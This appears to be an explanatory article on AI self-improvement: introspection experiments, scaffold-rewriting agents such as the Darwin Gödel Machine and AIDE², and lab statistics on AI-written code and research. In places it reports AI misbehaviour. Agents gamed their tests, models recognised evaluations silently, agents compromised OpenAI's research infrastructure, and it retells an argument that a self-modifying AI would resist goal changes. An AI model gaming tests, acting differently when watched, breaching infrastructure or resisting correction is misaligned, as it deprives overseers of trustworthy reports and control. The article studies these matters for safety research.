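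An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named it correctly. Otherwise the model could have inferred the thought from what it had already written. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the regular commercial models never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreeing can't explain the result.

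In one odd failure, after Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injection.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) later found that the wording of the question can hide this ability. Researchers injected a concept while a model read some text, removed the injection, and then asked the model about it. At first, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points.

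Training can also hide a model's ability to notice injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied models whose weights are public, mainly Google's Gemma 3. The version trained only to predict text claimed to notice injections about as often when there were none as when there were. Models learned to tell the difference in later training, when developers taught them to prefer some answers to others. But that training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity behind refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept 24.1% of the time, up from 4.6%.

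The same team traced part of the mechanism and found that some features respond to a disturbance by suppressing others that would normally make the model output "no". The reports therefore depend on a real internal signal, which makes them harder to dismiss as play-acting.

However, a model can notice that something has disturbed a layer while knowing little about how the layer works. The addition example tests something closer to what a seed AI would need, and in that example the model's account was wrong. If networks ever understand their own design, they may learn it mainly as researchers do, by running experiments on copies of the network.

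### Interpretability research done by AI

Models have begun to do that research. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent, built by Anthropic in 2025, that questions another model, analyses data and uses interpretability tools. In one case it hypothesised that its target recommended bottled water too often, then checked. A later Anthropic system finds unexpected behaviour in a model's transcripts and edits the prompts to see what causes it. Anthropic has run thousands of these investigations and uses the measured results to judge how well interpretability tools predict a model's behaviour.

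*Mechanist* (2026) goes further towards automating the whole process. One agent proposes hypotheses about how a network works. Another designs an experiment to test each hypothesis, choosing from 32 interpretability methods, then writes and runs the code. The system records what it has established so that later rounds don't repeat the work. A person supplies the research question and can step in between rounds, but doesn't have to. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the agents in all four published case studies.

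People still seem to matter most in explaining mechanisms. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that software increasingly finds which parts of a network are responsible for a behaviour, but working out what those parts do together still largely requires human analysis. Language model agents do better at explaining single features. In *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, an agent that proposed rival explanations and tested them against each other produced better explanations than those written in one attempt.

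Barez and colleagues mention that when researchers gave such agents tools for looking inside a model, the tools brought no clear gain over trying different prompts and reading the answers. Such tools did seem to help in the experiment with the hidden motive, so the benefit may depend on the tool and on how well the model hides what the agent is looking for.

Using Claude to study how language models compute is the closest thing so far to the self-study that Yudkowsky described, and it will probably improve as the models do. But these projects aim to explain networks to people. Using those explanations to build a more capable network is a separate step, and deep learning has mostly advanced without it.

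### Why would a self-modifying AI keep its goals?

The second job of self-understanding was to keep the AI's goals intact. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would want to do this without anyone forcing it. An AI judges every possible action by its present goals, including rewriting those goals. A Friendly AI expects that unfriendly goals would lead it to do unfriendly things, which it doesn't want, so it has a reason to reject the change. Yudkowsky later compared this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die.

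With this argument, Yudkowsky also warned programmers who hoped to control an AI with built-in prohibitions. A mature seed AI can change any part of itself, so a rule survives only if the AI sees a reason to keep it. If programmers replaced a fast sorting routine with a slow one, the AI would notice and switch back. Yudkowsky thought it would treat an arbitrary moral rule in much the same way. He wrote, "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI", and argued that if it stopped wanting to be Friendly, the programmers had already lost.

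This gives an AI a motive to protect its goals, whether they are good or bad, but not the ability. To protect them, it must be able to tell which changes would affect them. Yudkowsky wrote that the result could be catastrophic if an AI made decisions about its own goal system out of habit, so it should always examine such decisions consciously and at great length.

He also assumed that goals would be stored in a separate part of the program that ordinary learning couldn't change. Positive feedback might strengthen a useful rule of thumb, but it should not be able to alter the AI's highest goals or wipe out whole systems of thought, which he said could happen in a neural network. Developers now train neural networks with this kind of feedback. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and values, without the model approving each adjustment.

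### The problem of trusting an equal

Yudkowsky's institute later tried to make the argument precise. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models a self-modifying AI as an agent that approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn. The pattern repeats like tiles on a floor, and each agent is supposed to have the same goals as the one before it.

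In the simplest version, an agent acts only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is good by the standard of its goals. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The parent can't list everything the successor will ever do, especially if the successor is smarter. It can reason only in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is good.
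2. If T proves that an action is good, then the action is good.
3. So whatever the successor does will be good.

The second step looks harmless, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks it. Write □φ for "T can prove the statement φ". Löb showed that:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves. If it could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

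When φ is "1 = 2", the claim "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" means that T never proves that 1 = 2, since 1 doesn't equal 2. To prove this claim, T would have to prove its own consistency, and Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind can't do that.

The parent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor can trust only a successor whose system is weaker still. An AI that started with a hundred such levels would run out after a hundred generations, even though each generation was supposed to be better than the last.

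This is a problem for designs like the Gödel machine, which change themselves only when they have a proof that justifies the change. It matters less for agents that accept a high probability instead of a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their goals, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

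A problem with being only fairly sure came up in the online discussion of this work. An AI that makes a great many changes to itself needs extremely high confidence in each one. If each change has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals have only a 37% chance of surviving a billion changes. Defenders of formal proof thought nothing else could give enough confidence. But an AI that made only a few large changes could accept a much bigger risk each time.

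### When the successor is a new network

Both lines of work assume that the AI can state its own goals and examine its successor's goals. A company that trains a new model can't do either very precisely. It writes down how it wants the model to behave, trains it on examples and ratings, and tests the result. A model put in charge of training its own successor would have the same limitations.

One participant in the 2023 exchange concluded from this that a model with goals of its own might not want to train a better model, because it would have trouble making sure that the new one shared those goals. Under Yudkowsky's argument, such a model still has a reason to protect its goals, but in deep learning the way to do that may be to avoid having a successor. Its makers could not rely on this reluctance, since the model might be overconfident or might not care what comes after it.

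Tests of a new network are also weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's activations suggest that the model sometimes recognizes a test without mentioning it, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. Developers can try to compensate by controlling the training data, but a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues raised doubts about that approach too.

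*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, then train a second model, the student, further on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, though its training data contained no readable mention of them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it reliably in several OpenAI models.

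If preferences can pass between models this way, a developer could inspect every line of a successor's training data and still miss a preference it passes on. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on a form of training called LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, an addition of "rank" 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the full grid. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at much higher and lower ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

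The effect also depended on an irrelevant detail of the prompt. In one experiment with the Chinese model Qwen, the student was trained with a standard opening line that gave its name and maker. With the same line in the test, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, compared with 12.9% without the line and 8.9% before training. Turning off the added weights only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the other animals tested this way.

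These results make it unlikely that subliminal learning, at least in this form, would reliably carry a model's values into its successors, but they don't entirely rule it out. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it further trains customers' models, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation holds for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably. In addition, the student in both sets of experiments was a finished language model that received a little more training. A successor trained from scratch on a mixture of human and machine-written text might pick up different things.

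## Do AI systems rewrite their own code today?

Several AI systems now rewrite the code they run on, and some become much better at programming or research by doing so. They rewrite the scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the model, and leave the model's weights unchanged, so they don't need to understand the weights.

Most of these systems use the same loop. A model reads the agent's code and proposes a change, such as a better tool for editing files. The changed agent then tries a set of tasks that a program can score. If it does well enough, it becomes a starting point for further changes. People choose the tasks and usually write the rule for which versions to keep.

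Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran an early version of this loop. They wrote a short "improver", a program that takes another program, asks a language model for several better versions and returns the best one. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve. They judged each new improver by the quality of the programs it produced:

score of improver I = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the test tasks

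Here s is a first attempt at a task, u is the function that scores attempts, and L is the language model. L never changed, so a new improver could do better only by using the same model more effectively.

Using GPT-4, the improvers got better over the first few rounds at producing programs for a puzzle about strings of bits. One of them also beat the original on five tasks it had not practised. The score rose from 21% to 75% on finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another task. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, self-improvement made the results worse. That fits Yudkowsky's view that a program needs some intelligence before it can make itself more intelligent.

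Later systems differ in how much of the scaffold they can change. The system in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) can change only an agent's memory, including its stored skills and the rules for when to use them. The model, the agent that edits the memory and the test each edit must pass stay fixed, and the paper calls the loop "bounded". The system still raised Claude Opus 5's success rate on simulated retail customer service from 72.4% to 87.9%.

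### Tests instead of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was supposed to adopt a change only after proving it worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system begins with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
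2. The parent goes through the records of its own attempts at the test tasks and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and goes on to more tasks, up to 200 for the most promising agents.

The researchers ran 80 rounds, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the changes. On SWE-bench, a test of real problems from open-source software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains were fairly mundane. The first agent could only view or replace a whole file, but later ones could work on a few lines. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

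The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, even after it had produced better agents. That version improved at first but soon slowed down. The two versions differed only in whether the agent making the changes could itself improve, so the result is some of the best evidence that rewriting a scaffold can be strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

A third version had no archive and always modified the latest agent. It did worse, because one bad change made the next good one harder to find. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only the current best would have discarded them.

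The gains didn't depend on one model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23% to 33%.

But a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent only matched good open-source agents designed by people and was still behind the best commercial ones. The system couldn't change its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues considered letting it rewrite training code, but left that for later because training a model takes so much compute.

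They also assumed that an agent better at coding tasks would be better at rewriting itself. That is plausible, since rewriting its own code is a coding task, but Zelikman and colleagues had warned that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at improving itself. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses this by judging an agent partly by how well its descendants do.

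### An agent that does AI research

The company Weco AI has applied the loop to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which consists of an editor and the agent it edits. The edited agent trains models, writes algorithms for contest-style problems, and improves the scaffolds of other agents.

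For each task, the agent has a fixed budget in dollars, so a new version can't score higher by spending more. The agent sees one set of scores as it works, and the system then grades its answer on hidden data. The system keeps a rewrite only if its average grade on the hidden data is higher than the best so far. The editor then works on that version.

In an eight-day run, the editor proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's commercial agent, which people had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

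These grades could overstate the progress, because the system had used them to choose the winners. So Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. The final version matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on all of them. Some of the largest gains came on a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem the system had not used to choose rewrites. However, an earlier version, from the 47th proposal, did better than the final one on two of the benchmarks.

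The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of its work into its prompts. The final version spread its effort over five strategies, and every five steps it tried a different strategy on its best solution. It also replaced the history with a short summary, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks and left more of the budget for further attempts. On a separate set of tasks, the final agent gamed its tests in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the original, though nothing in the loop rewarded this reduction.

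#### Did the improved agent become a better improver?

Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but by Yudkowsky's test the main run was weak self-improvement, because an editor that never changed worked on a growing stock of code. The editor was Weco's commercial agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and the agent it edited ran on Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

They then ran an "ignition test". They used the version from the 47th proposal as the editor in three new runs of 50 steps. In three other runs, with the same starting point, Weco's commercial agent remained the editor. The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 with the new editor and 0.782 with the old one. The new editor got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the old one. The runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that the new editor was faster,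 and more runs would have cost too much.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did seem to benefit from improving its editor. One likely reason for the difference is that the machine's first editor was deliberately crude, while Weco's commercial agent was already very good. If so, strong self-improvement may be easiest to find in systems that people have done the least to improve.

An agent's results vary from one run to the next, so AIDE² can also give a poor rewrite a good grade by chance, and all later rewrites then build on it. The final agent's code is complicated, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which parts produce the gains and which are leftovers from earlier rewrites. A scaffold is much easier to read than a network's weights, but selecting only for scores does little to keep it readable.

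### Choosing changes by reading them

Testing every new agent is slow and expensive, and it may favour changes that help only on the test. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, tried to improve agents without this testing. In their system, ELITE, a model reads the agent's code, finds seven limitations and writes a separate fix for each. It then compares the fixes, decides which work well together and combines them into one new agent. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and can use its tools, but nobody tests it on programming tasks until the process is over.

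The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
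| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

Unlike ELITE, the other two systems had used the results on SWE-bench Pro to choose their agents. The three scores there differed by less than two tasks in a sample of only 60. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE was clearly ahead, and the systems that relied on testing had barely improved or got slightly worse.

That result conflicts with the 2025 experiment, in which an agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled its score on Polyglot. A possible explanation is that the first model lacked basic tools, such as a better way to edit files, that improve results on any test. A stronger model may already work well with crude tools, so most of the remaining gains would be specific to the test.

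The stronger model also made a large difference by itself. Ren and colleagues started with the same simple agent as the 2025 experiment but ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it solved 64% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks before anyone changed its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 50% on that benchmark after 80 rounds. The two experiments used different samples of tasks, but using a newer model seems to have helped more than two weeks of self-rewriting did.

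Reading code is an unreliable way to judge it. In one ELITE run, six of the first seven fixes produced agents that scored between 77% and 83% on SWE-bench Pro, while the other produced one that scored 3.3%. The combined agent scored 81.7%. Four more accepted updates raised the score by only 5 points, and two of them made the agent worse. When the researchers removed the automatic checks, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

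They also tried testing the seven fixes on 30 tasks and keeping the best one, instead of combining them. This raised the score on SWE-bench Pro to 91.7% but gave lower scores than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. They ran this version only once, so the differences may be partly due to luck.

ELITE is closer than the other systems to Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that improves itself by knowing what its parts are for. But it understands only the parts of its scaffold, and the model it uses to understand them is still a black box.

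### When the changes reach the training

A system can also work on the code that trains the next model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that does some of this. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that Gemini models rewrite the better programs, and another program, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

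AlphaEvolve doesn't edit its own scaffold, but Google has used it to speed up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, a calculation that training repeats constantly. This made the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

So the loop does change the weights, but only those of the next model, and one pass produces very little improvement. If Google spent the saved time on more training, it would have about 1% more compute. Under the scaling laws measured by Hoffmann and Gundlach and their colleagues, that would lower the reducible part of a model's loss by between 0.09% and 0.15%. Many such savings could still matter, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system's algorithms now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. But a faster routine trains the same model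 with less compute, without giving it a new way to think.

Agents can influence a model's weights more directly by choosing its training data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three agents picked public data on mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code to train three small models. Each agent had five rounds and saw test results after every round. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised the average score on separate tests by 2.3 points. Another made its models slightly worse on average.

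In seven of the nine pairings of an agent with a model, the best results on the tests the agent could see came before the last round, so the agents often couldn't keep improving a model even for five rounds. The agents were training other, much smaller models, so none of the gains improved the agents themselves. The scaffold again made a large difference. With the same model making the choices, the average gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points across scaffolds.

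### Does self-revision level off?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a simple condition for when a loop like this must slow down. Suppose an agent keeps revising a piece of work. Its quality starts at V₀, each round adds some gain η, and the agent has no way to raise the quality above B. Then:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If the work starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the gains can't total more than 0.3. At most three rounds can add 0.1 or more, and the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent can avoid this only if the ceiling keeps rising, and even then it will level off if its gains keep shrinking.

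The mathematics is elementary, so the argument depends on what determines the ceiling, B. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that B depends on the set of changes the agent can reach. Trying more often with the same tools doesn't enlarge that set, but a new tool might. For example, an agent that writes a script to run tests in isolation might then be able to check repairs that it couldn't check before. On this view, the ceiling can rise for a while even though the weights are fixed, until it reaches a final limit set by the model. Both the rise and the final limit are assumptions, not results. If they are right, safety auditors should look at changes to the scaffold as well as new training runs.

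The evidence comes from agents revising ordinary code, not their own scaffolds. In one experiment, two Claude models had four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. The stronger model's average gain per round, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. Some of that decline was inevitable, because a solved problem leaves no room for improvement.

The researchers also looked at 401 sessions in which programmers had worked with AI. Each saved change tended to be about 77% as large as the one before. The figure was 86% in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so human programming levels off similarly. People tend to make the big changes first and polish later, which could explain the pattern in both groups even if nothing limited the changes they could make.

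Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, which they haven't run, to test whether adding tools to a model's scaffold expands the set of changes the system can reach. Researchers would keep the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and give the system many attempts at each task. If it solved tasks with a new tool that it had never solved in many attempts without it, the set must have grown.

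The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to this experiment, because its model stayed fixed while its score more than doubled. But one of its improvements was to make several attempts and pick the best, which finds good answers more often without necessarily producing any that the system couldn't have produced before.

Benchmarks also cap scores at 100%, so an agent's gains on a fixed test must shrink even if its abilities continue to grow. This partly explains the small later gains in the ELITE run, which ended at 86.7%. Levelling off on such tests is therefore only weak evidence against a takeoff.

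### How far up the 2002 ladder?

Yudkowsky's four stages of self-improvement are another way to judge these systems. A compiler is at the first stage, a system whose search needs rapidly increasing resources is at the second, and one that always has more to improve is at the third. The fourth is the only stage at which the system's own changes sometimes reveal new kinds of improvement.

| System | What it rewrites | What stays fixed | Stage |
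|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | The model and the scoring | Second |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | The model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents | Third, with signs of the fourth |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people give it, including some that train Gemini | Its own loop and the scoring programs | Third |
| AIDE² | The research agent's scaffold | Both models, the acceptance rule and, in the main run, the editor | Third |
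| ELITE | The agent's scaffold | The model and the automatic checks | Third |

These placements are judgements, since Yudkowsky gave no measurements for deciding between stages. STOP belongs in the second stage because its improvements were mostly better ways of searching with the same model, though nobody measured how quickly further gains became harder to achieve.

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further because it was still finding useful features late in an 80-round run. The comparison with the fixed editor also suggests that some of its changes made new improvements possible, which is what the fourth stage requires. But the effect seems modest compared with the gain from a newer model.

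AIDE² was also still finding improvements at its 85th proposal. The ignition test could have put it in the fourth stage, but the result was inconclusive. Five of the ten rounds in the ELITE run produced no new agent, mainly because proposals or combined agents failed along the way rather than because of a lack of new ideas. AlphaEvolve can find new algorithms for many kinds of problem, but people still choose the problems and decide how to score the answers.

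Yudkowsky also predicted that if an AI had taken over only a few small parts of its own design, an improvement to the AI might lead it to improve those parts again, but the second round of gains would be small compared with what the programmers contributed. This describes the present systems quite well, because they can rewrite the whole scaffold, but most of their ability comes from weights that someone else trained.

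He used a separate scale for how well an AI understands code. At the second level, an AI can recognize that two differently written pieces of code serve the same purpose, which he said no AI of 2002 could work out for itself. Current models do this routinely, and AlphaEvolve has reached the third level, where an AI can invent and test new algorithms. At the fourth level, an AI could connect a general understanding of intelligence to its own thinking, and connect that thinking to its source code and stored data. A neural network's stored data includes its weights, which none of these systems can read.

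## How much of AI development is now done by AI?

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds are mostly research projects. AI is used to develop AI on a much larger scale at the companies that make the leading models, where models write most of the code, run many of the experiments and help train their successors.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks a different mixture of training text would make the next model better at mathematics. A few years ago, the researcher would have written the code to prepare the text, trained a small model on it, fixed any crashes and compared the scores. Now the researcher can describe the idea to a coding agent, which writes the code, starts the run, watches for failures and summarizes the results. Another model may check the code for bugs. The researcher decides whether to believe the result, and senior staff decide whether the change goes into the next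 big training run. If the new model is better, the company's researchers use it to work on their next ideas.

The AI in this loop improves its successor, as Good's machines would, rather than editing itself. Richard Socher, who was starting a company to automate AI research, summed up the loop's appeal in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*: "AI is code, and AI can code." AI can indeed write code, but a model also consists of weights. The loop also needs chips, electricity and people to choose its aims.

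People can also stop AI development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

In Yudkowsky's terms, the improver here is the whole laboratory. Each better model improves part of the laboratory, so the loop has an element of strong self-improvement, but the people who work there stay about as clever as they were. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much of the work the models do and how much that work matters.

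### Who writes the code?

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude's share of code contributions in September was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in April that OpenAI's models wrote or helped write a share of its code similar to the 80% at Anthropic, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*.

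These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, but not who decided what the code should do. They also depend on what a company counts. Anthropic thought its 80% figure was a little low, because its tracking missed some of Claude's work and the other 20% included files that no human had written. Its leaders had already estimated 90% or more by a looser count that included scripts and experimental code. Some of the apparent rise by September could come from a change in how code was counted.

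The amount of code has grown even more. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

Engineers are unlikely to have become five times more productive in three months. An agent may use 200 lines where 50 would do, and when code takes so little effort to produce, people ask for things they would once have done without. Anthropic had called even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

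Some of the extra work is valuable without making the next model smarter. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service to customers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Probably nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes are a gain, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research.

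### Who leads the research?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring research more directly by tracking how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated.

Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI to estimate Claude's role in the company's AI R&D work. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, like the levels for self-driving cars. At the second-highest level the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

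*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, including 378 at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

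So Claude was grading Claude, which is an obvious weakness. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly AI's role grew. A task counts only once AI does most of the work, so a modest improvement in the model could have pushed many tasks past that threshold together. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much AI contributes to progress, since deciding what kind of model to train next may take less work than debugging a data pipeline but matter far more.

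According to the same report, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checking, and roughly 50 of those go to a person. So people at Anthropic judge the results they asked for but see very little of how the agents got them.

OpenAI published its own figures the same month. By mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort from agents for every one from humans. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Each day, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation on coding agents, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000.

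These are measures of effort, and an agent can spend eight hours on the wrong approach. OpenAI also tracked agents' success rates, which generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more compute, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

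OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### What have outsiders measured?

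The best-known independent measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives a model a set of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. By this measure, Claude Opus 3 could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks. The last increase was eightfold, or one doubling every four months, compared with an earlier trend of one every seven months.

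Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The hours are how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model runs. The 50% success rate used for this figure would be poor for an employee, although the trend looks the same at 80%. The measure shows that models can do much longer tasks than they could two years ago, but not how much faster a company gets its work done when it uses them.

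METR tested that question with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task and compared the times. In early 2025 the tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second experiment that August, with newer tools and 57 programmers, and METR (2026) reported these results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
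|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same programmers, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, later | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, but the second experiment was skewed because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks for which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

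METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how large. The programmers weren't building language models, and they were using tools from late 2025. The early result is still a useful warning about self-reports, because the programmers had believed that AI was speeding them up.

Outsiders have also started to examine the companies' internal evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. By then, the models were scoring close to the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests.

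By autumn METR had much better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

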